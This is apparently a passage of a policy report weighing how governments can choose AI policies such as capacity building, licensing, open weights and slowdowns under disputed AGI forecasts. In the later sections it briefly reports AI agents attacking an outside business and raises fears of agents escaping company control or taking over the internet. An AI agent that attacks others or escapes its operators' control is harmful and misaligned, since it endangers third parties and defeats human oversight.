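The two sides disagree about how likely each of these dangers is, and forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ by decades. Officials therefore need a way to compare policies that works even when their advisers disagree about the odds.

### Small chances of large losses

The standard method is to compare expected values. An analyst lists the possible outcomes of a policy, multiplies the value of each by its probability and adds up the results. If a £300,000 house has a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down this year, the expected loss is £300. A device that halves the expected loss is worth up to £150 a year to an owner who cares only about averages. In general, a precaution is worth its cost *c* when

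p × r × L > c

where *p* is the probability of the disaster, *L* is the size of the loss and *r* is the share of the expected loss that the precaution prevents. A tiny *p* can justify a large *c* if *L* is large enough.

In *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* (2026), the philosopher Richard Chappell argues that people will eventually build superintelligence, that a reasonable person should allow at least a 1 per cent chance of its arriving within five years, and that nobody can be confident humanity would long survive it. He considers even a 1 per cent chance within a decade enough to warrant urgent research and precautionary measures, though he leaves open which measures. In an earlier essay, *X-Risk Agnosticism*, he suggested that society should spend something on reducing global catastrophic risks unless it can put the chance of disaster below about one in a million.

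Chappell complains that when other philosophers dismiss AI risk, he often can't tell whether they think the chance is negligible or think that a small chance should not affect policy. One commenter on his essay objected that the chance of superintelligence in any given decade is far below 1 per cent, because language models lack abilities it would need. The evidence of 2026 makes such confidence harder to defend. The commenter also objected that nobody can usefully research the safety of a technology that doesn't exist yet. This second objection is about *r* rather than *p*, and high stakes alone aren't enough to overcome it, because a precaution that would prevent nothing isn't worth taking, however probable the disaster.

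Winter and Bullock (2026) make the bolder claim in *Radical Optionality* that even if money spent preparing governments for AI had a 95 per cent chance of being wasted, the other 5 per cent would justify the cost a thousand times over. For that to be true, success would have to be worth 20,000 times the cost, or $20 trillion for a $1 billion programme. They have in mind a change as large as the Industrial Revolution, which could be worth that much in total. But a single programme would have to account for $20 trillion of the value. A programme with a 5 per cent chance of doing great good and a 5 per cent chance of doing equal harm would have an expected value of zero, even before subtracting its cost. Winter and Bullock recognise this danger and limit their claim to measures that seem likely to do more good than harm.

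### Probabilities without a basis

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (July 2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that expected-value reasoning fails for AI catastrophe because nobody can supply the numbers. Forecasters usually estimate a probability by counting how often similar events have happened, as a car insurer does with accidents among similar drivers. They call the similar events a reference class, and there isn't a good one for losing control of a superintelligence. People have tried the extinction of animal species and the Industrial Revolution, but neither is much evidence about whether anyone can build or control such a system. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that extrapolating from deaths AI has already caused would probably give a very low risk, but only for today's technology.

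Even without a reference class, a forecaster can sometimes calculate a probability from a model of how the event would happen. Astronomers can do this for asteroids larger than any they have seen hit the Earth, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size. Nobody has a comparable model of technical progress or of how governments will respond to it.

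That leaves personal judgement, and people's judgements differ widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and specialist forecasters spent months trying to persuade each other about the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance at 3 per cent and the median forecaster at 0.38 per cent. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 per cent or more, while a quarter of the forecasters gave figures close to zero.

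Narayanan and Kapoor show that we can't tell from a forecaster's record whether they overstate very small risks, which is the kind of error that matters here. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a figure below 1 per cent. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of ten thousand. With one common way of scoring forecasts, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that the other forecaster was better, and with another, about a trillion. The first method also gives an unlimited penalty to anyone who calls an event impossible and is wrong, so a forecaster who is unsure has a reason to round up.

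The consequences of a policy are as uncertain as the probabilities. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can reliably measure the benefits lost when a government restricts AI, or even tell whether a restriction makes catastrophe less likely. In the formula above, *r* could be negative. A reader of the 2024 essay added that an overall probability of doom is the wrong number for an official, who needs to know how much a particular policy would change the danger. There is no obvious baseline for measuring that change, because companies already try to make their systems controllable as a normal part of building them.

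These are good reasons not to use a survey's median in a cost-benefit calculation, but they don't show that governments can do without probabilities altogether.

### Refusing to name a number

A government that won't state a probability still acts as though it had one. Suppose a £1 billion safeguard would prevent £100 billion of damage in a disaster. Its expected benefit exceeds its cost if the chance of the disaster is above 1 per cent. Ministers who turn it down are betting that the chance is lower, unless they have another reason, such as a principle that the safeguard would violate, which they should state.

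Molly Hickman, then at the forecasting website Metaculus, made a similar reply to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*. They had written that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and that some policies are compatible with a range of risk estimates. Hickman asks how large the increase would be and what range they mean. Both claims depend on some model of the future, and readers can't easily check a model with no numbers in it. Narayanan and Kapoor do come close to giving a number. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15 per cent. They objected that this was about a thousand times too high for an optimist, which implies a threshold for optimism of around 0.015 per cent.

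Hickman's essay also shows, by accident, that giving probabilities as numbers lets readers catch mistakes that a phrase like "very unlikely" would hide. She imagines someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and the chance of an AI-enabled attack on the American power grid at 1 per cent. After such an attack, this person would raise the first estimate to one in a thousand. These figures are inconsistent. If the attack has a 1 per cent chance, and catastrophe would then have a one in a thousand chance, the overall chance of catastrophe is at least one in 100,000, ten times the starting estimate.

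Her best evidence that forecasting works comes from the war in Ukraine. In mid-December 2021, users of Metaculus collectively put the chance of a Russian invasion before 2023 at 34 per cent. On 9 February, Al Jazeera published an article headlined "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". Two days later Metaculus users raised their forecast to 70 per cent, and Russia invaded on the 24th. But forecasters had many earlier wars to learn from, and they found out within weeks whether they were right. The example therefore supports forecasting AI's progress on particular tests, which Narayanan and Kapoor accept, more than it supports forecasting extinction.

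Another reader of the 2024 essay replied that if nobody knows the odds, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary either. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof falls more heavily on the people calling for restrictions, because they want to limit the freedom of others. That is a political principle, not a finding about risk, so it needs a separate defence.

Officials can ask how probable AGI would have to be for each policy to be the best choice. People who can't agree on a probability may still agree on whether it is above or below that threshold.

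### An invented example

Suppose a government can wait, build state capacity by hiring experts and learning to test models, or restrict what companies may develop. The losses in this table are invented. Each combines the cost of the policy with the harm it fails to prevent, on a scale where 100 is the worst outcome.

| Policy | Loss if AI stays normal | Loss if AGI arrives | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
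| Wait | 0 | 100 | 70 |
| Build state capacity | 2 | 40 | 10 |
| Restrict | 20 | 30 | 20 |

Regret is the gap between a policy's loss and the smallest loss the government could have had in the same circumstances. If AGI arrives, the smallest possible loss is 30, so a government that waited will have lost 70 more than it needed to.

If *p* is the probability that AGI arrives, the expected loss is 100*p* from waiting, 2 + 38*p* from building capacity and 20 + 10*p* from restriction. Building capacity has the lowest expected loss when *p* is between about 3 and 64 per cent, so someone who gives AGI a 5 per cent chance and someone who gives it 60 per cent should choose the same policy.

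That result depends on capacity being cheap and useful. If capacity cost 10 instead of 2 in the normal case, AGI would have to be more than 14 per cent likely to justify it. If it cost 2 but reduced the loss from AGI only to 90, the threshold would be about 17 per cent. A sceptic who doubts that government agencies would achieve much therefore has a better argument against capacity than one who only thinks AGI is unlikely.

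Restriction is better than capacity only if the probability of AGI is above about 64 per cent, because its outcome is 18 worse than capacity's if AI stays normal and only 10 better if AGI arrives. Restriction looks worthwhile against waiting at any probability above 22 per cent, so comparing it only with waiting makes it look much better than it is.

A government that trusted no value of *p* might choose the policy whose worst loss is smallest. The worst losses are 100, 40 and 30, so it would choose restriction. It would make the same choice if AGI had a one-in-a-billion chance, because this rule ignores the odds. If it minimised its largest regret instead, it would choose capacity, because regret also includes losses from caution that turns out to be unnecessary. Two officials who consider themselves cautious could therefore accept every figure in the table and still choose different policies.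 A weakness of the regret rule is that adding another policy to the list can change the ranking of those already on it.

Restriction might backfire, for example by pushing development to countries with fewer safeguards. If that raises its loss under AGI from 30 to 60, restriction is worse than capacity whether or not AGI arrives, and the worst-loss rule switches to capacity too. If restriction has a chance *q* of backfiring, its expected loss under AGI is 30 + 30*q*, which exceeds capacity's 40 when *q* is more than one third. Restriction is then the wrong choice even if AGI is certain. When the disagreement is about whether restriction works, better forecasts of AGI's arrival won't settle it.

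### Precaution

In its strictest form, the precautionary principle forbids an activity until the people who want to do it have proved it safe. Winter and Bullock object that regulation can also do harm. They think excessive rules on nuclear power prolonged air pollution that probably killed hundreds of thousands of people. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued more generally that every course of action, including doing nothing, carries some risk, so a principle that forbids risk would rule out every option.

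Sunstein keeps a narrower version of the principle for harms that would be catastrophic and that nobody can give a meaningful probability. Regulators may reasonably give special weight to the worst case and try to eliminate it, he argues, but they must still consider what they would give up and what new dangers they would create. In the example, this is close to minimising the worst loss, except that officials must also ask whether reducing the worst loss from 40 to 30 is worth losing 18 more in the normal case. They also have a reason to investigate whether restriction might backfire before they adopt it.

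Some scholars treat extinction as an infinite loss, so any chance of it, however small, would outweigh any finite benefit. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment makes it rational to believe in God. Winter and Bullock accept the logic but doubt that it favours restricting AI, because authoritarian states would almost certainly continue the research and powerful AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. If restricting AI and allowing it both carry some chance of an infinite loss, a government can't choose between them by comparing expected losses, because both are infinite.

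Winter and Bullock prefer to start from the observation that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run. They admit that this is almost as rough a guide as the precautionary principle. The historical record is also biased, because nobody would be here to study it if an earlier technology had destroyed civilisation.

### Robustness

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute describes several groups of "no regret" policies, including early warning systems, more technical expertise in government and rules for reporting accidents. They would also count the evidence a policy generates as one of its benefits. A reporting rule, for instance, might show that a feared kind of accident never happens.

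A strict rule of doing no harm would reject state capacity in the invented example, because capacity brings a loss of 2 and no benefit if AI stays normal. In practice, the rule has to tolerate small losses. It is hard to decide how small without some idea of the odds, so the rule reduces but doesn't remove the need for probabilities.

A policy can also help in every scenario and still be far too weak in the worst one. Accident reports would be useful if AI remained a normal technology, and probably also if a company was about to build a superintelligence, but they would not stop the company. Officials who adopted only uncontroversial policies could pass many sensible measures without addressing the danger that worried half of their advisers.

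Narayanan and Kapoor don't fully follow their own rule. They recommend that governments cautiously promote open models, even though this would be dangerous if a superintelligence arrived, and they rely on governments to change course in time. But nobody can recall a model's weights once people around the world have copied them. A government could stop later releases, which would be enough only if the models already published weren't dangerous.

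### Keeping options open

Mistakes matter less when a government can correct them. Winter and Bullock therefore want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and build up the ability to regulate well later. They make four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility within ten years of transformative AI, which they define as AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
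2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, or how best to govern it.
3. A technology with such important military uses will need some government oversight.
4. The capacity to provide that oversight takes years to build.

Without the fourth assumption, there would be little reason to start now. If the government could build capacity overnight once AGI was certain, waiting would lead to losses of 0 and about 40, and would never be worse than building early. Waiting leads to a loss of 100 only because the government would act too late. Winter and Bullock argue that agencies need years to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and obtain suitable legal powers. If that takes three years, and unmistakable evidence appears one year before the danger, a government that waits for the evidence will be two years late.

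Institutions are also slow to notice exponential trends. Winter and Bullock note that the International Energy Agency underestimated the growth of solar power for more than a decade, repeatedly predicting that it would level off or fall while the industry kept growing by about 25 per cent a year.

Many of their measures would give officials better information. Companies would publish their safety policies and send more sensitive results to a federal agency in confidence, and auditors would later check whether the companies were following their own plans. The Commerce Department proposed such a reporting rule under President Biden. Winter and Bullock calculate that it would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. The measures would also protect employees who tell the government about a serious danger, even if nobody has broken the law. California protects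 employees who disclose catastrophic risks only if their job is to assess, manage or address those risks.

Governments would also test models themselves, share the results with allies and set security standards to help companies stop foreign spies from stealing model weights. To do this, they would have to hire people who can earn far more at AI companies. Winter and Bullock suggest a reserve corps of private experts whom the government could call on in an emergency. Britain's AI Security Institute has about ten times the funding of its American counterpart, but Winter and Bullock think even the British institute gets far too little. They call their strategy radical because they would spend almost any amount of public money on it.

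One proposal is to write laws that officials can update quickly. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, DeepSeek released a cheap model built on one whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. If SB 1047 had become law, changing its threshold would have taken another bill, whereas a regulator could have amended a threshold set by regulation. Some rules could also take effect only when a stated trigger occurs, such as a model showing dangerous abilities in a test.

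A government with more capacity may be too eager to use it, or may use it against its opponents. Winter and Bullock take both dangers seriously. They rely on elected politicians to supervise the agencies and deliberately leave wider emergency powers off their list. They think skill at testing models would do little to help a government threaten its own citizens. That is plausible for testing alone, but the same experts would also know how to use the most capable models for whoever was in charge.

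Some options disappear unless a government acts early. Winter and Bullock recognise this in the case of theft, since a company can delay the release of a dangerous model only if nobody has already stolen it. The same reasoning applies when a company publishes the weights itself. To keep the option of controlling a model, a government would have to stop the company from publishing it, and that restriction has real drawbacks. Keeping options open is therefore good advice for most of the measures on Winter and Bullock's list, but a government will sometimes still have to choose between restricting too early and restricting too late.

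### Restricting freedom on disputed grounds

Even if every calculation favoured restriction, Narayanan and Kapoor would still object in principle. They argue that a liberal state should not limit freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. On this view, the government owes the people it restricts an explanation they could accept, and a forecaster's guess is not enough. In their experience, many of the scholars who opposed SB 1047 did so because they thought the government was exceeding its legitimate authority for reasons they found unconvincing.

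Taken literally, this principle would have ruled out much of what governments did in the spring of 2020. They closed schools and told healthy people to stay at home while reasonable people disagreed about how deadly covid-19 was and whether closures would work. An infection that spreads exponentially is easiest to contain early, when the evidence is weakest, so a government that waited until no reasonable person could object would have missed its best chance to contain the virus. Particular closures may still have been unjustified or lasted too long.

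Support for the pandemic restrictions did not depend entirely on a contested forecast. People disagreed about the death rate, but few denied that the virus was contagious and already filling hospitals. New evidence arrived every week, and governments could lift a rule when the evidence changed. Restrictions meant to prevent an AI catastrophe have neither advantage. The catastrophe has not begun, and it may take years to learn whether people can control much more capable systems. By then, a temporary rule could have become permanent.

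Nuclear safety is a harder case for Narayanan and Kapoor. The United States has required licences for civilian reactors since the 1950s, before the industry had a long record of accidents to learn from. An operator can't escape the requirement by showing that reasonable people consider a meltdown unlikely. To justify the licence, it is enough to believe that a serious accident is possible and would harm people living nearby, who have not agreed to bear the risk and whose freedom also counts. Chappell observes in *X-Risk Agnosticism* that the stakes in a global catastrophe are much higher than those at an isolated reactor. But engineers understand how a meltdown happens and can test the equipment meant to prevent it, whereas nobody yet knows how to give an AI regulator similar assurance about a superintelligence.

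Narayanan and Kapoor offer a more useful test in their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They say that a restriction needs stronger justification if it is based on harm that has not yet occurred, if it burdens people not responsible for the harm, or if it bypasses the normal process of government. Stay-at-home orders issued under emergency powers had all three features to some degree. Reactor licensing has only the first, because legislators established it by statute and it burdens the operator, who would be responsible for a meltdown.

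This test gives different answers for different dangers from AI. If the government stops a company from releasing a model because a terrorist might misuse it, the burden falls on the company and its honest customers. American restrictions on encryption software had the same problem. Officials feared that criminals would use the software, so they imposed export controls and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later officials undid most of this, and encryption became the basis of online banking. By contrast, a company whose own agents might escape its control creates the danger itself, as a reactor operator does. OpenAI's agents had already attacked an outside business by the summer of 2026, so the case for requiring companies to contain their agents would not depend on a belief about superintelligence.

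Narayanan and Kapoor also ask supporters of extraordinary powers to say where they would stop, including whether they would ban open-weight models, require approval for every new release or limit researchers' movement between countries. This is a fair demand, and legislators have met it before. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The version that passed applied only to people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime, and a legislator could vote for it without believing that the internet would cause more bombings.

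## Which policies each view supports

Legislators can vote on many AI bills without settling the dispute about AGI, because the two sides want many of the same measures. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, sets out what Narayanan, Kapoor and three *AI 2027* authors agree on. It grew out of a two-day workshop that July, where people from both sides looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. The two sides mainly conflict over licences, open-weight models and slowing development, where measures that protect people from a superintelligence may harm them if AI is a normal technology.

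### What both sides would do

All five support laws requiring developers of the most capable models to disclose their safety measures. They also support independent audits that test models both during and at the end of training, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and a legal safe harbour for outside researchers. They favour governments hiring people who can evaluate models and follow the industry. All five oppose letting any current AI system control a data centre, nuclear weapons or a government's decisions on its own.

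The two sides want these measures for different reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor value accident reports partly because they show which feared harms are real. People who expect an intelligence explosion want an early sign that one has begun. A single reporting rule can serve both purposes, so both sides can support it while still disagreeing about AGI.

They are most specific about secrecy. All five think it would be dangerous for AI to improve rapidly in secret, and that companies should quickly share information about capability trends, safety incidents and control methods with the public. By that standard, both camps should be troubled that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

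The Asterisk statement also limits the agreement to the period before "strong AGI", which it defines as systems that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate with each other at least as well as the best humans. This is a higher bar than this report's definition of AGI. Both sides expect AI to behave as a normal technology until then, and accept that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt it could come so soon, because they think such a system would have to learn from long use in the real world. Their opposition to drastic controls therefore depends partly on this forecast and partly on principle.

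There is already evidence against one of the shared predictions. The five expected AI to speed up research before strong AGI, "but not dramatically so". A year later, METR's central estimate was that AI had doubled the speed of research at Anthropic, which is the threshold for dramatic acceleration in Anthropic's own safety policy.

Agreeing on audits is also easier than agreeing on what should happen when a company fails one. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law, SB 53, and keeps another as its real policy. He also thinks AI companies have not given outside evaluators all the access they promised. He wants audits with "teeth". But an auditor who can stop a release is in effect issuing a licence, and Narayanan and Kapoor would object to that.

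### Concentrating control or spreading access

Licences, limits on open weights and a coordinated slowdown appeal mainly to people who take AGI seriously. Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, instead recommend open release of models, wide access for defenders, and several regulators that ideally compete with each other.

If a government licenses only five companies to build the best models, its inspectors can watch all five for signs that a system is escaping control, and can order them to stop. But if the president or one of the five chief executives uses a model to spy on opponents, almost nobody else has a comparable system to detect or resist the spying. If anyone can download the best models, an opposition party can run them without permission, but so can a terrorist, and no official can switch off every copy if a model itself turns out to be dangerous.

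Narayanan and Kapoor conclude in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that compromise between the two approaches is unlikely to work. For example, if a licensing rule were weakly enforced, criminals would ignore it and honest small competitors would leave the market, so the rule would concentrate the market without keeping the technology from criminals. There is more room for compromise over timing. A government could ask a developer to let hospitals and software firms use a model for some months before publishing its weights. This would not satisfy either side if the model might be dangerous whenever it was released, but it would address many ordinary security problems.

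Narayanan and Kapoor also think that model-level controls often fail to prevent misuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, because the fraud lies in how the sender combines the email with stolen passwords and a fake website. Email filters and browser warnings work better, and they also work against fraudsters who don't use AI. The argument is strong for fraud, because victims can survive a few filter failures, but weaker for a pathogen that spreads by itself.

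The physicist Anthony Aguirre defends control, arguing in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that governments should stop companies from building AGI at all. He admits in one chapter, *Engineering the future*, that safety and decentralisation are in tension. But he thinks open weights are a poor answer to concentrated power, because anyone who has the weights can usually strip out the safeguards, and open operating systems have not ended the dominance of Microsoft, Apple and Google. He would rather have public or nonprofit developers, a public fund that owns shares in AI companies, and AI assistants with a legal duty to put their users first. Some of these would spread the money more widely, but a government-owned developer would give the government more power, which is one of the things advocates of open models fear.

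Some sceptics of AGI also doubt that openness is enough. Paul Ohm, reviewing Narayanan and Kapoor's work for the law journal Jotwell in June 2026, agrees that people who call AI unprecedented should bear the burden of proof. But he thinks the pair's recent essays focus too much on resilience and too little on the few investors and companies that stand to profit. Stanford Critical AI's *Stanford, are you awake?* calls on governments to treat AI like electricity, aviation and the internet. Treating AI as "normal" in this way wouldn't necessarily mean regulating it lightly, since regulators have to approve an airliner before it carries passengers.

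### The case against extraordinary intervention

Narayanan and Kapoor argue most fully against nonproliferation in "Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?", a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it responds to anticipated harm, burdens people who are not to blame, and bypasses normal government. They place voluntary testing before release low on this scale and call export controls on chips modest. Requiring a licence for each release or banning open weights would rank much higher.

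The main practical argument against nonproliferation is that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium. Nuclear nonproliferation required a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. It was at least partly enforceable because nuclear weapons require a material that is very hard to make. The methods for building AI are widely known, and Narayanan and Kapoor think rival states can match the best models within months. A government that insisted on nonproliferation would therefore have to keep extending its controls, from chips to open weights, then to customers' access to companies' own models, and perhaps to what researchers may publish. Narayanan and Kapoor expect later digital technologies to prompt demands for similar controls, so that a response to one danger would become a permanent expansion of state power.

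Aguirre argues that because only a handful of companies make specialised AI hardware, governments could check how much computing each developer uses and enforce limits through the supply chain, partly with security features built into the chips. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the barrier to entry keeps falling as better algorithms reduce the computing developers need and hardware gets cheaper.

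Both could be right. As a hypothetical example, suppose that a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ operations to train today and the law forbids anything above 10²⁵. If better methods cut the requirement by two-thirds each year, developers will be able to build the same model legally in a little over two years. The government could keep lowering the limit, but the limit would then cover more and more ordinary firms. Scarce chips can delay a capability, particularly at the frontier, but they can't keep it rare for as long as uranium has kept nuclear weapons rare.

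The essay's historical precedents, encryption software and bomb-making instructions, concern information, which is even harder to contain than hardware. The American government controlled the export of encryption and wanted manufacturers to build in back doors so that officials could always read private messages. Protesters printed the source code of an encryption algorithm on T-shirts. The government had to give up most of those restrictions. The bomb-making law, in its final narrow form, targets wrongdoers and does not restrict the information itself.

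Both precedents favour restraint, but both involve dangers that a society could survive while it corrected its mistakes. A criminal who encrypts his messages still has to commit the crime himself, whereas an AI agent might carry out part of it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that governments sometimes gained lasting powers in response to a new technology. Terrorists' use of dynamite, for example, helped bring about the FBI's surveillance system.

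They would instead strengthen the places an attack would hit. Experts would use AI to look for weaknesses in schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, and bug bounties (payments to people who report software flaws) would extend beyond technology companies' products. In biology, suppliers would screen orders for synthetic DNA, officials would track dangerous materials, and trusted experts would try to make dangerous compounds to find gaps in the controls. These measures are consistent with the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, in which practical work was the main obstacle. They would also help against attackers who don't use AI.

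### Whether resilience would come in time

Thompson disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about AI's dangers rather than its effect on jobs. According to their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, he thinks AI is abnormal because it develops new capabilities that even its developers did not expect, and that this justifies stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous. They complain, with some justification, that he doesn't specify the restrictions, since a 30-day delay and a ban on open weights would have very different downsides.

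His point about surprise is still a serious objection to resilience. Screening DNA orders protects people from a danger that officials have already identified. If the next model is good at something nobody thought to test, there may be no equivalent defence. General preparations such as spare hospital beds and backup power would also help with surprises, but only to a limited extent.

In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that publicly available models were at most a few months behind the most capable ones, and that open-weight models were only months behind the best closed ones. They conclude that restrictions delay access too briefly to be worth much, and that governments should focus on defences. But a short gap also gives defenders little time to prepare. A hospital, for example, can't replace its equipment in a few months.

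If the gap is four months and hospitals need two years to prepare after learning of a new capability, they will be exposed for 20 months. A restriction that doubled the gap to eight months would reduce that to 16. If hospitals had started preparing a year earlier, they would be exposed for eight months without the restriction and four months with it. On these invented figures, Narayanan and Kapoor are right about which measure deserves priority, but the restriction is still useful, and more so for defenders who are already well prepared. They partly accept this, writing that limits on access might help in the short run.

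The larger difficulty is that resilience requires legislators to provide money, agencies to cooperate and thousands of institutions to act. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the American government is poor at all of this after decades of accumulating procedures and veto points. A president can restrict a company without anyone else's help, and voters may enjoy seeing the burden fall on the firms that created the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if governments neglect resilience, events will force them to adopt harsher and less effective restrictions later. That is a good argument for starting early, but it doesn't settle what an official should do if the money hasn't come and a dangerous model is due for release next week.

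### Proposals to slow development

If defences need more time, governments could try to make the frontier itself advance more slowly. Aguirre would go furthest. He defines AGI as a system that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence at or above the level of the best humans, and he would have governments forbid that combination. They would take four steps:

1. Require developers to measure and report the computing they use to train and run AI.
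2. Set hard limits on both, so that systems become neither too powerful nor too fast.
3. Make developers strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault, for harm from systems that combine the three properties.
4. Demand stronger guarantees of safety from more dangerous systems before anyone builds or releases them.

Companies could still build what he calls Tool AI, which might be expert in one field or broadly useful under close human control. Keep The Future Human concedes that cures for some diseases would come later and that this is a real loss, but argues that people can still get the benefits of AGI later but may be unable to undo a disaster. This argument is persuasive only if the limits hold everywhere, since a country that stopped alone would delay the benefits without preventing the disaster. A ban has some public support. According to *AISN 65 measuring automation and superintelligence*,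 more than 50,000 people had signed a Future of Life Institute letter calling for a prohibition on superintelligence.

The open letter "Pacing the Frontier", which employees of leading AI companies published on 28 July 2026, asks for much less. It asks the US government to support international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development (quoted in Zvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that more than 1,200 people had signed by the next day, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to wanted the option of a slowdown later, with a third party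 to support it.

The laboratories need outside help because they face a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither defected. A laboratory that slows down while its rivals continue loses customers and staff. If its rivals slow down, it can gain a lead by continuing. A promise to stop is therefore unreliable unless somebody can verify it. Open weights make verification harder because more people have to keep the promise. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* points out that the same laboratories had been championing openness only days before.

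#### Amodei's plan

Amodei called for stronger measures as the year went on. His June essay on AI policy argued that governments should be able to intervene in the release of dangerous systems, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress in AI capabilities themselves, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

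He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting the evaluators. Both sides of the AGI dispute can support outside evaluation, because it produces evidence whichever side that evidence favours. Limits on the rate of progress are harder to justify to someone who expects AI to remain a normal technology.

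Amodei also believes that researchers could greatly reduce the risk if they had another year or two to study current models, which misbehave in instructive ways. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have been pointless because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers could have learned little from them about controlling dangerous systems. Amodei has unusual access to the models, and outsiders have little means of checking his judgement.

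At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the plan into five principles for legislation. The most novel would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days after training a new model before using it to improve the capabilities of later ones, with narrow exceptions for safety work (NTV, *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi*, 2026). Authorities could also halt the training or use of extremely capable models that failed to meet safety standards. Anthropic began a voluntary 14-day waiting period and postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

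A waiting period would matter most if self-improvement became very fast. A 75-day wait would add about a fifth to the time between generations if a company needed a year to produce each one, but would more than double it if the company needed only 60 days. Even the minimum wait of 60 days would allow no more than six generations a year, half the maximum in Toby Ord's example, where each loop takes at least a month. A company could easily evade the limit, however, if it could update a model continuously and deny that it had trained a new one.

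Some critics object to Amodei as the plan's advocate. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) welcomes the attack on commercial pressure but points out that Amodei's company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and doubts that the industry should regulate itself. Amodei now says much the same about self-regulation. Casar thinks the plan is too weak and told followers that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control" (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026).

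The governments whose cooperation Amodei needs were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump refused to slow down and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI. Amodei gave China some grounds for suspicion, since he wants its agreement on safety while the United States continues to deny it advanced chips. He considers a complete pause undesirable partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. It would be hard to persuade either side to accept an agreement that left it permanently behind, even if both feared losing control of their systems.

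### Laws and accords of 2026

Most of the federal measures that took effect in 2026 were voluntary or came from the executive alone. Congress mainly produced drafts.

| Measure | Which view supports it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| June executive order: developers may show the government a new model for up to 30 days before release | Both | In effect, voluntary |
| Export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | AGI-serious, in aim | Public access returned after several weeks |
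| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which encourages independent scrutiny of AI companies | Both | Signed in September, voluntary |
| Hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents | Both | Announced in September |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | AGI-serious | Before Congress |
| Anthropic's draft bill: officials can halt a model if a judge agrees | AGI-serious, with a narrow test | Sent to members of Congress |
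| Obernolte-Trahan draft, which would override state AI laws for three years | Neither, as far as it removes state regulators | Draft |

The export controls had all three of Narayanan and Kapoor's marks of an extraordinary intervention: officials acted on anticipated harm, honest customers lost access along with everyone else, and Congress had no part in the decision. Officials then judged that GPT-5.6 had similar capabilities, and OpenAI had to delay its full release and divide it into restricted tiers. Nolan says the policy has few rules and little transparency. Someone who takes AGI seriously could support the power to restrict a model but object to this use of it, particularly if they also worry about how much control a president has over AI firms.

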